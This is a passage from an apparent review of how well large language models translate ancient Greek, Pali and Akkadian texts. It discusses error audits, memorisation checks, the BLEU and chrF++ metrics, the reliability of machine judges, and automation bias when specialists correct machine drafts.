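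Across the ten passages from the recipe book, the correlation between the share of rare words and the average score was −.97. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score fell in an exact straight line as the share of rare words rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The correlation is therefore extremely strong, but much of its strength comes from two of the ten passages.

Eight of the passages have between 15% and 23% rare words and average scores of 79 or more. The other two have about twice as many rare words and average scores of 29 and 38. These two are so far from the rest that a straight line would fit all ten passages well almost regardless of how the eight were arranged. When the team left out the two extremes, the correlation weakened to −.71, and word rarity accounted for 50% of the variation in scores, down from 94%. With eight passages, a correlation that strong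 would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

The team also calculated a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the passages and so gives extreme values less influence. For all ten passages it was −.88. It seems safe to conclude that passages with more rare words tend to be translated worse, but not that each additional rare word lowers the quality by a predictable amount. Two passages have the same share of rare words, 19.3%, but the models translated one without a critical error and each made one critical error in the other.

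No passage had between 23.3% and 39.7% rare words, so the study cannot show where in that range the models start to fail badly. Both passages where the models failed are full of ingredient names. Rare words might do less harm in a philosophical argument, where the surrounding sentences help to explain them.

The mechanism is plausible, since a model has little chance to learn a word that rarely appears in its training text. It also fits the evidence from Akkadian, where the best system in the 2025 competition did much worse on words that were absent from its training data. The team proposes counting rare words as an easy way to flag passages for a specialist, since it requires no translation.

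### Were the models repeating translations they had memorised?

The high scores on *On Mixtures* would mean much less if the models were paraphrasing the published translations. Zainaldin and colleagues checked the wording for signs of this.

They first used BLEU to compare the machine translations with human ones. For *On Mixtures* they used the two published translations, and for the recipe book a translation that one of the specialists made for the study. The average BLEU score was 33.3 for *On Mixtures* and 17.1 for the recipe book. Harder Greek does not seem to explain the whole gap. When the team left out the three worst passages from the recipe book, the specialists' scores for the two works came within 2.1 points of each other, but BLEU was still 47% lower for the recipe book. The models' English was closer to the human wording for the work with published translations, as one would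 expect if the models remembered some of that wording.

*On Mixtures* had two reference translations and the recipe book had only one, which weakens this evidence. A match with either reference raises a BLEU score, and the team acknowledges that the extra one may have inflated the gap.

Next they compared the *On Mixtures* translations with each published version separately. The BLEU scores lay between 13 and 36, whereas the team would expect verbatim copying to score above 50. Wholesale repetition is therefore unlikely, but a model could still learn from a published translation what a difficult term means and then express it in different words.

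The best evidence that the models can translate without relying on memory comes from the recipe book, which averaged 93.1 without its three worst passages even though the models had no English version to draw on. The team concluded that memorisation probably plays some role but can't explain the pattern of errors, which clustered around technical vocabulary. That seems right. But the book's translations were less reliable than this average suggests. Even without those three passages, only 62% of them passed the strict rule, compared with 87% for *On Mixtures*.

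### The Pali audit

*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, June 2026) covers a much larger set of translations, from Pali, the language of the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, but examines them far less closely. Four models (Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) translated 1,700 passages with a median length of 34 Pali words. The models saw each passage without the rest of the discourse, and their step-by-step reasoning was switched off or kept to a minimum.

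The team used a program to find the unusual translations among the 6,800, not all of which were marked. It compared them with three established English translations, by the monks Sujato, Thanissaro and Bodhi. An embedding model turned each translation of a passage into a list of numbers, placing versions with similar meanings close together. The team averaged the three human versions to find their centre, then divided the machine version's distance from the centre by the average distance of the human versions, and called the result drift. If the human versions lie 0.2 from the centre on average and the machine's lies 0.5 away, the drift is 2.5.

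The 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 went to a panel of three other language models, which were not told who had produced them. The panel classified each one by majority vote as a valid variation, a minor error or a major error. A co-author with formal training in Pali separately marked 300 translations from across the range of drift and agreed with the panel on 80% of them.

### Telling a variant from an error

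The audit defines errors by their effect on the reader. A valid variation may differ from all three human versions in style, terminology or interpretation, as long as it is defensible. A minor error is one a careful translator would correct, but the reader still gets the main meaning. A major error would materially mislead someone who had only the translation, for example about who did what, whether the text affirms or denies something, or what point of doctrine it makes.

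Metzger and colleagues illustrate the difference with two verses. In one, the daughters of Māra, the Buddha's tempter, promise their father that they will bind a man and bring him back under Māra's power. One machine translation has them say "we will bind you", which makes their father the captive. All three human translations have "him", and both the author and the panel called this a major error. Its drift was 2.48.

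In the other verse, a monk begs for alms without first enjoying worldly pleasures because he doesn't know when his time will come. The machine's version is terse and uses "beg" where the human translators have "seek alms" or "go for alms", but nothing is missing or changed. The author and the panel both accepted it, although its drift was 4.67, nearly twice that of the mistranslated verse. Drift can show that a translation is unusual, but someone still has to compare it with the Pali to find out whether it is wrong.

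If a model repeats a doubtful reading from one of the human translators, its version will closely resemble theirs and may never reach the panel.

### How many Pali translations were wrong

The panel judged 865 of the 1,203 flagged translations to be valid (72%). The rest divided equally into 169 minor and 169 major errors.

| Model | Flagged | Major errors among them | As a share of all 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
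| GPT-5.5 | 224 | 9 (4.0%) | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 257 | 18 (7.0%) | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 302 | 26 (8.6%) | 1.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 420 | 116 (27.6%) | 6.8% |

The differences among GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude could be due to chance, but Grok was clearly worse. Omission was the most common type of major error overall, with 52 cases, but 48 of those were Grok's. For the other three models together, the main problems were doctrinal terms and confusion about who does what to whom.

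Major errors became more frequent as drift increased, from 7.9% of translations with drift scores between 1.5 and 2 to 51.6% of those with scores above 3. The real relationship may be somewhat weaker, because the team's published prompt for the panel includes each translation's drift score, and the author could see the score too. Although the prompt warns against assuming an error, a judge who knows that a translation is an extreme outlier may be more likely to rate it harshly.

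The figures in the last column of the table are minimums because they leave out errors in the 5,597 translations that the program did not flag. The author marked 200 of these and found 3 major errors and 35 minor ones. If that sample is typical, the unflagged translations contain about 80 more major errors, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 30 to 240. Adding 80 to the 169 gives a major error rate of about 3.7% for the four models together. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) reports a similar rate of 2.9% for three mostly cheaper models, also based on the verdicts of a machine panel.

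The rate of minor errors is less certain, partly because it depends on how abbreviations are scored. Pali scriptures abbreviate often because so many phrases recur. Metzger and colleagues counted an unexpanded abbreviation as at least a minor error, and 60 of the panel's 169 minor errors were of this kind. A model given only one passage often cannot recover the missing words.

### Comparing the Greek and Pali results

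Comparing the Pali and Greek error rates requires adjusting for length, because the Galen passages are about five times as long. By the estimate above, fewer than 4% of the Pali translations had a major error, while 13% of the translations from *On Mixtures* and 57% of those from the recipe book had a critical one. If each Pali passage has a 3.7% chance of a major error and the errors are independent, a stretch of five passages has a 17% chance of at least one, which is close to the figure for *On Mixtures*.

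Even this comparison is loose, because the severity labels don't correspond. The Galen team had a "major" level between minor and critical, and some of those errors would probably count as major in the Pali audit too. If so, the Greek translations look worse, since 21 of the 30 from *On Mixtures* contain at least one major or critical error. The judges also differed, with specialists marking every Greek translation and a machine panel supplying most of the Pali verdicts. The Pali audit's author checked the panel, but that check was not independent of the study.

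The models in the Pali audit were also newer, so a lower error rate could reflect better models, easier texts or more lenient judges. Neither study can separate these explanations, because no model translated both languages under the same marking.

The Pali passages are more like *On Mixtures* than the recipe book, because they all have published English translations that are free to read online. In *PaliBench*, Metzger and Phophichit (2026) had tested ten slightly older models on the same 1,700 passages. The best reached a BLEU score of 63.3, above the 50 that Zainaldin and colleagues associate with verbatim copying. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a translation is more likely to match one of three reference translations than a single one, and Buddhist scripture is full of stock phrases. Still, memorisation is at least as serious a possibility for Pali as for Galen, and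 the audit contains no untranslated text that could be used to test for it.

The two studies also differ on whether models fail on the same passages, and a second model is a more useful check if they don't. In the Pali audit, 150 passages had at least one major error, and in 132 of them the panel found major errors in only one model's translation. Some shared errors may have gone unnoticed, because the panel saw fewer than half of the other translations of those 150 passages. The rest had too little drift to be reviewed. In Galen's recipes, where specialists marked everything, the models often failed on the same passages.

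## Can automatic scores or machine judges replace the specialist?

Having specialists mark every passage, as they did for Galen, is slow. A computer can grade the same translations in minutes, either by comparing them with a human translation or by having a language model judge them. The later Akkadian work relied on the first method, and the Pali studies mostly on the second. Either method could replace a specialist if it detected the same errors.

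### How BLEU and chrF++ work

BLEU measures how many of the words and word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a reference translation. In the example from *Deep Past Challenge*, the reference is "Itūr-ilī has received one textile of ordinary quality." The counts below reproduce the article's scores for the two flawed translations, with the full stop counted as a word.

| | "He has received one ordinary textile" | "Ordinary quality textile one received by Itūr-ilī." |
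|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 5 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Pairs | 2 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| Sequences of three | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Sequences of four | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Penalty for shortness | × 0.61 | × 0.88 |
| BLEU | 20.8 | 7.6 |
| chrF++ | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| Competition score | 32.2 | 21.0 |

BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root. A zero would wipe out the whole score, so the program counts the first zero as half a match, the second as a quarter, and so on. For the translation without the name, this gives

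(5/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 × 0.5/3)^(1/4) = 0.343

The reference has nine words and the translation six, so BLEU also applies a penalty of e^(1 − 9/6), or 0.607. The product is 0.208, usually written as 20.8.

The scrambled version scores poorly because none of its word pairs occur in the reference. One pair fails to match only because BLEU treats "Ordinary" and "ordinary" as different words. With a lowercase "o", the score would rise from 7.6 to 13.3.

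chrF++ compares strings of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, as well as single words and pairs. For each length it calculates precision (P), the share of the translation's strings that occur in the reference, and recall (R), the share of the reference's strings that occur in the translation. It averages each over all the lengths and combines them as 5PR ÷ (4P + R), which gives recall more weight. The translation without the name has an average precision of 0.718 and an average recall of 0.463, and so scores 49.8. The scrambled version scores higher because it contains every letter of "Itūr-ilī".

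The competition's combined score is the square root of the product of BLEU and chrF++. Both the combined score and BLEU alone rank the translation without the name first, while chrF++ alone ranks it second.

### What a missing "not" costs

Neither score gives extra weight to words that the meaning depends on. Suppose the reference for the line about the king and the temple is "The king does not go down to the House of God on the 21st day." Changing "does not go down" to "goes down" reverses the meaning, but the translation still scores 70.1 BLEU. A correct translation, "On the 21st day the king does not descend to the temple," scores 18.0. chrF++ would also rank the wrong translation higher, since it shares far more of its letters with the reference.

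In a longer text the loss is very small. Removing one word from an otherwise perfect translation of L words leaves one word pair, two three-word sequences and three four-word sequences without a match. That lowers the four fractions by an average of about 1.5/L, and the penalty for shortness takes off another 1/L. In total the score falls by about 250/L points, or a quarter of a point in a text of 1,000 words, whether the missing word is "not" or "the".

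### Seven scores compared with specialists

Zainaldin and colleagues tested seven automatic scores on their 60 translations of Galen. BLEU, chrF++, METEOR and ROUGE-L count the words or strings a translation shares with a reference translation, though METEOR also accepts synonyms. BERTScore turns the words of both versions into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context, and measures how close the lists are. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained on human ratings of other translations. The table gives each score's correlation with the specialists' marks.

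| Score | All 60 | *On Mixtures* | *Composition of Drugs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | .75 | −.10 | .85 |
| COMET | .60 | −.07 | .62 |
| METEOR | .53 | .02 | .55 |
| chrF++ | .53 | .00 | .55 |
| BLEU | .45 | −.08 | .42 |
| ROUGE-L | .34 | .13 | .24 |
| BLEURT | .32 | .00 | .18 |

BERTScore accounts for 56% of the variation in the specialists' marks and BLEU for 20%, based on squaring their correlations. But the figures for all 60 translations come almost entirely from the recipe book, where the specialists' marks ran from 0 to 100. Any score that drops when a translation is terrible will do fairly well on such a collection. When the team compared just the ranking of the recipe translations, only BERTScore (.71) and COMET (.65) still clearly tracked the specialists' judgments.

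Nearly all the translations of *On Mixtures* were good, and no score had a detectable relationship with their marks. Thirty translations are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and the marks were so close together that a few minor errors could change the order. Still, on this evidence, using these scores to pick the best of several good translations seems no better than picking at random.

Individual cases are more worrying. The specialists' marks fell sharply on the two passages about drugs that every model translated badly, but COMET's average fell only from 77.3 to 72.5. COMET gave 73.3 to the GPT-5 translation that the specialists had marked 0. BLEU made the opposite mistake with another GPT-5 translation. The specialists gave it 95.7, but BLEU gave it 9.1 because its wording differed from the reference.

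Readers can also mistake a score for a percentage. In June 2026 CSMC, a manuscript research centre at the University of Hamburg, published an article that gave the 2023 Akkadian network a "comprehension rate" of 3.7 out of 10 from transliteration and 3.6 from cuneiform. These are almost certainly the network's BLEU scores, 37.5 and 36.5, divided by ten. The article's figure is close to the share of translations that the specialist found proper, but only by coincidence. The same conversion would give GPT-5 a comprehension rate of less than 1 out of 10 for the passage whose translation specialists marked 95.7.

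A more basic problem is that all seven scores require a human translation for comparison. A specialist had to translate the recipe book before the machine's version could be scored, and would have to do the same for an unpublished tablet, which is the work the machine was supposed to save.

Some neural networks estimate a translation's quality from just the original and the translation. Metzger tested a cut-down public version of one of these, COMETKiwi, on translations from Pali, and it ranked them little better than chance. Language models have done much better at this.

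### Measuring agreement with a machine judge

Researchers usually test a machine judge by having a person grade the same translations and counting how often the two agree. The raw percentage can mislead when most of the translations are good. In the audit by Metzger and colleagues, the co-author trained in Pali accepted 227 of 300 translations. A judge that accepted everything unread would have agreed with the co-author 76% of the time, only slightly less than the panel's 80%.

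Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement between two judges and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

In a later study, Metzger labelled 500 translations as 310 valid, 99 with minor errors and 91 with major errors. A panel of stronger models labelled the same translations as 213, 170 and 117. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would match on "valid" for 310/500 × 213/500 of the translations, or 26.4%, on "minor" for 6.7% and on "major" for 4.3%, which adds up to 37.4% agreement by chance. The observed agreement was 72.4%, so agreement corrected for chance is (0.724 − 0.374) ÷ (1 − 0.374) = .56.

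The panel in the earlier audit had higher raw agreement, but its kappa was only .42 because about 65% agreement would be expected by chance.

| | Earlier audit | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Max | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Agreement with the author | 80.0% | 72.4% |
| Kappa | .42 | .56 |
| Errors found | 37 of 73 (50.7%) | 185 of 190 (97.4%) |
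| Major errors recognised as major | 10 of 15 | 85 of 91 |
| Reported errors that the author confirmed | 72.5% | 64.5% |

The earlier panel was too lenient and the stronger one too strict. The earlier panel accepted about half of the translations that Metzger wanted corrected, but all of those had only minor errors. It reported five major errors as minor, but it still flagged them. The stronger panel missed very little but flagged 102 translations that Metzger considered valid, nearly always for a supposed minor error.

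The figure of 97.4% is probably too high. For the sample of 500, Metzger deliberately chose many translations that the panel had already called wrong. This left relatively few that the panel had accepted, and only those can contain errors it missed. Adjusting for the panel's verdicts on the whole collection lowers the share of errors found to roughly three-quarters. That estimate depends on only five missed errors, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

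These tests provide only limited evidence about untranslated texts. Both panels saw published human translations alongside the Pali, three in the audit and one in the later study, and only one person supplied the human labels in each study. Nobody knows how often two people trained in Pali would agree on the labels, so a kappa of .56 might be close to the best any judge could achieve, or far below it.

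### Agreement among the judges themselves

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges. It uses the share of pairs of judges that agree on each item. If two of three judges say "minor" and the third says "valid", one of the three pairs agrees. It averages these shares over all items, then corrects for chance agreement using how often the judges as a group chose each label.

Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, reported a Fleiss' kappa of .37 for three small models that judged 1,303 items from Pali, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan texts. The models decided whether a program had matched each piece of the original with the right piece of an existing English version, which should be easier than judging a translation. Pairs of models gave the same label 74% to 86% of the time, but most of the labels were "defensible", so much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

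The judges' disagreements affected which method appeared to make the fewest major errors. The study compared three ways of matching the texts: a single request to a model, an agent that could run code, and the same agent with a reviewer. One judge found 18, 6 and 2 major errors respectively, and another found 20, 10 and 8. The third found 35, 59 and 55, so a study that used only this judge would have concluded that the single request made the fewest major errors rather than the most.

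Relying on a single judge is common. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual work or for low-resource languages. Fifteen of them used judges from only one family of models. Twenty-three compared the judge with people or an answer key in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English, and the judge then graded other languages without being checked in them. Eight made no such comparison.

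The same survey cites a study of 25 languages in which the average Fleiss' kappa was about .3 and consistency was worst in the low-resource languages. Using larger models did not directly improve consistency. The survey also cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher marks than people did when the people disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and languages not written in the Latin alphabet. Most of the models in this literature are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

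### Why nine judges can be worth two

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of English sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

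For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if both always go wrong on the same items. The average was .391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .391) = 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1 ÷ .391, or about 2.6.

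All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same ability would be right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of English questions, the best model was more accurate than the panel.

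Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But the human annotators' disagreements with the majority were much less correlated than the models' errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that more accurate judges can be even less independent. Their judges chose the better of two answers to a question. Five small models, each used with two prompts, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92%, but their errors had a correlation of .56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

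Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since three judges that answer correctly will all be marked wrong when the key is wrong. The team tested the effect of faulty labels only on the small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels hardly matter.

The number of effective votes measures independence, which is only part of what makes a panel accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined the small models with six leading ones into a panel worth 3.8 votes, but its majority was right less often than that of the three leading models alone. A panel worth few votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 judging set-ups was worth about 2.6 votes but outperformed every one of its members.

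None of these experiments involved translation, but the Pali studies show a similar pattern. In the earlier audit, Qwen alone agreed with the author on 82.7% of the translations, slightly more than the three-judge panel it belonged to. In the later study, GPT-5.5 alone reached 73.0% and the panel 72.4%. The differences are too small to show that one judge is better than three, but there is no sign that the other two judges helped.

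Unanimous approval from machine judges doesn't prove that a translation is correct, because the judges may miss the same errors. Suppose that each of three judges misses 30% of errors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 2.7% of errors. Now suppose that half the time they behave as a single judge, which makes the correlation between their misses .5. All three would then miss 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7%, or about 16% of errors. A mistranslated rare plant name is likely to be among these, because judges that have seldom encountered the word have little basis for correcting a translator that has seldom encountered it either.

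### Where machine judges do best

Machine judges got their best result on a simpler task than labelling errors. Metzger also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark each translation from 0 to 100, this time using only the Pali and the English, and ranked the translations by risk from the average of the three marks. In random pairs drawn from the 500 translations, where only one of the two had a major error by Metzger's own labels, the ranking put that one at higher risk 92.4% of the time. None of the automatic scores tested on Galen came close to this on good translations, and this method needs no reference translation.

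The figure was 97.0% when measured against the panel's labels on a larger sample. The same three models had produced those labels, so this figure is probably higher partly because they repeated their mistakes. The comparison with a person's labels is therefore more reliable.

The ranking also depended on the judges being stronger than the translators. Metzger chose translation models below the top tier. When models of that same class did the judging, with none judging its own work, the figure fell from 92.4% to 78.9%. A scholar who translates with the best available model has no stronger model to judge the translation. Kohli cites a proof that when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, statistical correction can at most halve the number of human-checked examples needed.

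Pali also makes this kind of test easier, because the judges' training data may have included the published English translation, even though Metzger left it out of the prompt. The ranking worked almost as well on passages with unusual vocabulary as on formulaic ones, at least by the panel's labels, which is some evidence that the judges were not just relying on familiar phrases. A text that nobody has translated would be a better test.

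Machine judges are already choosing between translations of Akkadian. The third-placed team in the Deep Past Challenge trained a small version of Qwen to pick the better of two candidate translations for each sentence. Nobody seems to have compared such a judge's choices with an Assyriologist's.

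## Do specialists judge well when they start from a machine's draft?

If automatic scores and machine judges can't replace specialists, readers depend on how well specialists check. Seeing a machine's draft first may change which mistakes specialists make. No published experiment seems to have tested this with translations of ancient texts. The closest evidence comes from scholars who filled gaps in damaged texts with a machine's help, and from translators who corrected machine drafts in modern languages.

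### Two Assyriologists judge blind

Lazar, Saret and colleagues (2021), in *Filling the Gaps in Ancient Akkadian Texts*, trained a language model to fill gaps in transliterated Akkadian and had two professional Assyriologists, both co-authors, judge its proposals. The team hid signs that survive on the tablets, so it knew what the scribe had written. For each gap, the Assyriologists saw five candidates in random order: three from the model, the original text, and a distractor, a stretch of Akkadian picked at random from elsewhere. They marked each candidate as plausible or implausible without knowing its source. Each judged 70 gaps, for a total of 700 verdicts. All the texts were royal inscriptions, a genre they both knew well.

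For gaps of one or two missing signs, the Assyriologists accepted on average at least one of the three proposals for each gap. For gaps of three signs, they accepted about one proposal in six.

Lazar and colleagues included the original and the random distractor to test the judges. Rejecting the original was a mistake, and accepting the distractor almost certainly was too. They published the rates of these two mistakes only as error bars on a chart, without figures, but reported that the Assyriologists could usually rule out the distractor and also tended to reject the original. The team used the two rates to mark out a range in which the model's real performance might lie, without calculating a corrected score, and concluded that the experts had probably underestimated the model.

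A single corrected figure is possible in principle. If specialists accept a share a of good readings and a share b of bad ones, and accept a share s of the model's proposals, then the share of proposals that are really good is

(s − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose they accept 80% of originals, 5% of distractors and 40% of the proposals. The corrected share is 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or 47%. (These numbers are invented.)

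Random distractors are a poor substitute for a machine's mistakes because they seldom fit the grammar or the subject, whereas the model selects its proposals to fit the surrounding text. If specialists accept 25% of the model's bad proposals, the corrected share falls from 47% to 27%. The experiment shows that two Assyriologists could recognise text that didn't belong, but it didn't measure how often they would accept a wrong reading that looked right.

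Where two judges marked the same Akkadian candidates, they agreed closely (kappa = .79). This shows that they applied similar standards, but both could still have rejected the same originals.

### Restoring inscriptions with Ithaca and Aeneas

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its academic partners have run the best-known experiments on whether such models help. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) presented Ithaca, a network that restores Greek inscriptions and estimates when and where they were written. The researchers hid between one and ten characters of undamaged text and asked two people to restore them. Both people could search the inscriptions in the training data for similar wording. They also worked with a ranked list of Ithaca's 20 most likely restorations.

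Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a larger test of Aeneas, a later model for Latin, in which 23 historians worked on 60 inscriptions. They restored the texts and estimated their dates and places of origin, first unaided and then with either a list of similar inscriptions that Aeneas had found or both the list and Aeneas's own predictions.

The table shows the restoration results. The character error rate is the share of an answer's characters that someone would have to change to correct it, so lower is better. The Aeneas figures come from ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*.

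| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaca: gaps restored correctly | 25.3% | 61.8% | 71.7% |
| Ithaca: character error rate | 59.6% | 26.3% | 18.3% |
| Aeneas: character error rate | 39% | above 21% | 21% |

In both experiments, people working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. There is less evidence for the other tasks. Assael and colleagues did not test whether Ithaca helps people date or place inscriptions. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* reports that historians became faster and more accurate at both with Aeneas.

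The Ithaca result is often quoted without its main qualification, which is that the historians tested were two graduate students. *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026) cites a rise in "historians' restoration accuracy from 25 to 72 %", as Assael and colleagues do in their abstract. The students had seven years of training and made about 50 restorations in two hours. Assael and colleagues wrote that the two were not yet at the level of established specialists and did not represent historians in general. An established specialist would probably start well above 25% and have less to gain. The Aeneas group, which ranged from master's students to professors, started with a lower error rate and gained less, though the two experiments used different languages and texts.

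### What happened when the model was wrong?

Assael and colleagues don't give separate results for the gaps where Ithaca was wrong, but they report that its top 20 restorations included the correct one for 78.3% of gaps in the full test set. If the students' gaps were typical, the list lacked the right answer about 22% of the time.

The published figures don't show whether the students still found answers that Ithaca didn't offer them. They could have failed on every gap where the right answer was missing from Ithaca's list and still reached 71.7%, if they picked the right answer 92% of the time when it was listed. They could also have reached 71.7% by solving a quarter of those gaps, which was their success rate without help, and picking correctly from the list 85% of the time.

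For Aeneas, neither Google DeepMind's summary nor the press coverage separately identifies the cases where the model misled someone. The order of the tasks also makes the gain harder to interpret, because if the historians returned to an inscription they had already worked on, part of the gain could come from the second look. But they had committed to their own answer before seeing the machine's, so they were probably less likely to adopt the machine's uncritically.

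Aeneas also raised the historians' confidence by 44%. That is good only if their confidence rose more when the model was right than when it was wrong. Evans (2025), in *AI for the ancient world*, thought that filling gaps was probably the least useful in practice of Aeneas's functions, because a speculative restoration can lead unwary readers to unsafe conclusions, whether a person or a machine produced it.

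In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) tested more experienced people. The developers of Apollo Restore, a language model for damaged Greek texts, recruited 20 papyrologists, epigraphers and philologists, some of whom had published hundreds of texts. These scholars worked on real gaps, where nobody knows the right answer.

In one test, specialists compared Apollo's first choice with the published editor's restoration where the two differed, without knowing which was which. On everyday papyri such as receipts and letters, they preferred the editor's reading 55% of the time and Apollo's 16%, and rated the two equal 21% of the time. McGovern and colleagues' headline figure is that Apollo's restorations are at least as good as the human ones in 77% of cases. This figure is much higher because it includes the 63% of gaps where Apollo and the editor agreed. An editor's restoration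 is itself a conjecture, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than a match with hidden text. The team acknowledges that the study measured what specialists find plausible rather than what is correct.

In another test, the scholars restored short texts under time pressure, half of them with Apollo and half with only a database search. For the three gaps the team describes in detail, one of the eight scholars who worked without Apollo found the published restoration, compared with all six who had it. In one case, experts overlooked that the missing word was the name of the man issuing a tax receipt, which appeared elsewhere on the receipt as the signature.

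So a machine's proposal can remind a specialist of evidence that is already on the page. But in all three cases the right answer was first or second on Apollo's list, and McGovern and colleagues don't report how often anyone accepted a wrong one. Two epigraphers did reject 4 of 15 restorations as incorrect or unlikely, and evaluators noticed that Apollo had taken a word for street paving to mean bedding, a sense more typical of papyri than of stone inscriptions.

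### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions. It can lead people to adopt a wrong answer or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. Anchoring is a related effect in which a person's final judgement stays close to what they saw first, even if they mean to judge independently.

The 2023 Akkadian network mistranslated the spelling *an-na-ku* as "I" instead of "lead", an error that shows how a machine's draft could affect a specialist's judgment. A specialist reading the text without a draft has to decide between the two words, but one who has just read "I" in the draft already has a reading that fits the signs. *Stoicheia* (2026), a paper on another model for restoring Greek, gives a similar warning about machine restorations: "The danger is not that it is wrong but that it is fluent".

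To measure the harm directly, researchers would have to give specialists some passages with a correct draft, some with a wrong draft and some with no draft. If specialists did worse with a wrong draft than with none, the difference would be the effect of the bias. The published results for Ithaca and Apollo don't include this comparison.

Studies of modern translation come closer to answering this question. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5 translate a British editorial into French twice, once with a plain request and once with a prompt asking for varied wording and natural French constructions. Two experienced translators marked the errors in both drafts. Twelve master's students in translation, who didn't know the purpose of the study, then corrected the drafts, six on each.

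The students with the more idiomatic draft seemed to make fewer changes, leave more of the machine's errors in place and correct fewer of them successfully. The study covered only twelve students and one 594-word text, so it isn't conclusive, and the errors in one draft may have been harder to spot. But the result is worrying because newer models generally write more fluently.

The drafts also influenced the students' vocabulary. A simple measure of variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was 0.506 for the plain draft and 0.534 for the idiomatic one. After correction, the averages were 0.503 and 0.530, so the difference hardly changed, although the students had 110 minutes to rewrite whatever they liked. But the study found no significant difference in sentence structure between the two groups after correction.

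Scourneau and De Faria Pires also cite a 2022 study by Volkart and colleagues, in which students left about half of the machine's mistakes uncorrected. Unless the students had to consult the original first, they mostly ignored it and edited the translation by itself. A cuneiform specialist who checked the transliteration only when the English sounded odd would miss the dropped "not" in the line about the king and the temple.

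Professionals may be more thorough. For *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 professional translators, 24 of whom corrected drafts translated from English into Italian or Dutch in the main experiment. The team planted 13 critical errors in the drafts, such as a negated statement or a changed number. Some translators saw highlights on words that were likely to be wrong, and others saw plain text. Translators found most of the planted errors under all three kinds of highlighting. This is encouraging, since a reversed negation is the kind of error that readers of translated Akkadian have to worry about. But these translators knew English very well, and an error inserted by a researcher may be easier to spot than one a model makes because the wrong reading fits the context.

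### Does starting from a draft save time?

Translators of modern languages usually do well when they start from a machine's draft. Sarti and colleagues cite earlier work in which translators who corrected machine output were more productive than those who translated from scratch, with no loss of quality. But a better draft doesn't always save more time. Slator, a trade publication, reported a complicated link between draft quality and working speed in a 2021 experiment in which 30 professionals worked with the output of 13 translation systems.

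In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, no kind of highlighting of likely errors made translators consistently faster either, and their usual speed mattered more. Two-thirds of those with highlights took up to twice as long on biomedical texts as they did without them, but the same proportion were up to three times faster on social media posts.

The evidence for ancient texts comes from the Apollo experiment. The scholars needed a median of three minutes per text without help, and the model saved them an average of 1.3 minutes. They were faster on only 11 of the 20 texts. They were also filling a few gaps, which is a much smaller job than checking a whole translation against a tablet. Nobody appears to have timed an Assyriologist producing a checked translation with and without a machine's draft.

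Researchers also need to check the quality of the translations before counting the time saved as a benefit. People can finish sooner because the draft spared them work, or because they looked at the original less.

### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Two specialists who check the same translation separately can compare the errors they found to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and seeing how many turn up in a second.

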